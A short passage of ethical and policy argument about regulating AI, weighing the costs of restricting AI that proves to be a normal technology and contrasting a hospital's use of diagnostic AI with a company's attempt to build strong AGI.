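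She should also consider the harm of restricting AI that turns out to be a normal technology. People would wait longer for its benefits, a few companies could gain more power, and defenders might lose tools they need against attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic restrictions would make a world with normal AI much worse. These harms could be serious, but a government could usually lift the restrictions if it later found the harms too great. That gives her a reason to prefer narrow restrictions with a review date over a permanent ban on a broad range of AI.

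Both sides of the debate over whether AI is a normal technology agree that today's AI is one. A hospital's use of a diagnostic system can therefore be judged much like driving, as permissible if the hospital takes care and pays for the harm it causes. Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology, so a company can't use the comparison with driving to justify trying to build it within the next few years, even if it is unsure whether it will succeed. The company would need another justification, and until it had one, a person could reasonably object to the attempt while still using the company's existing products.
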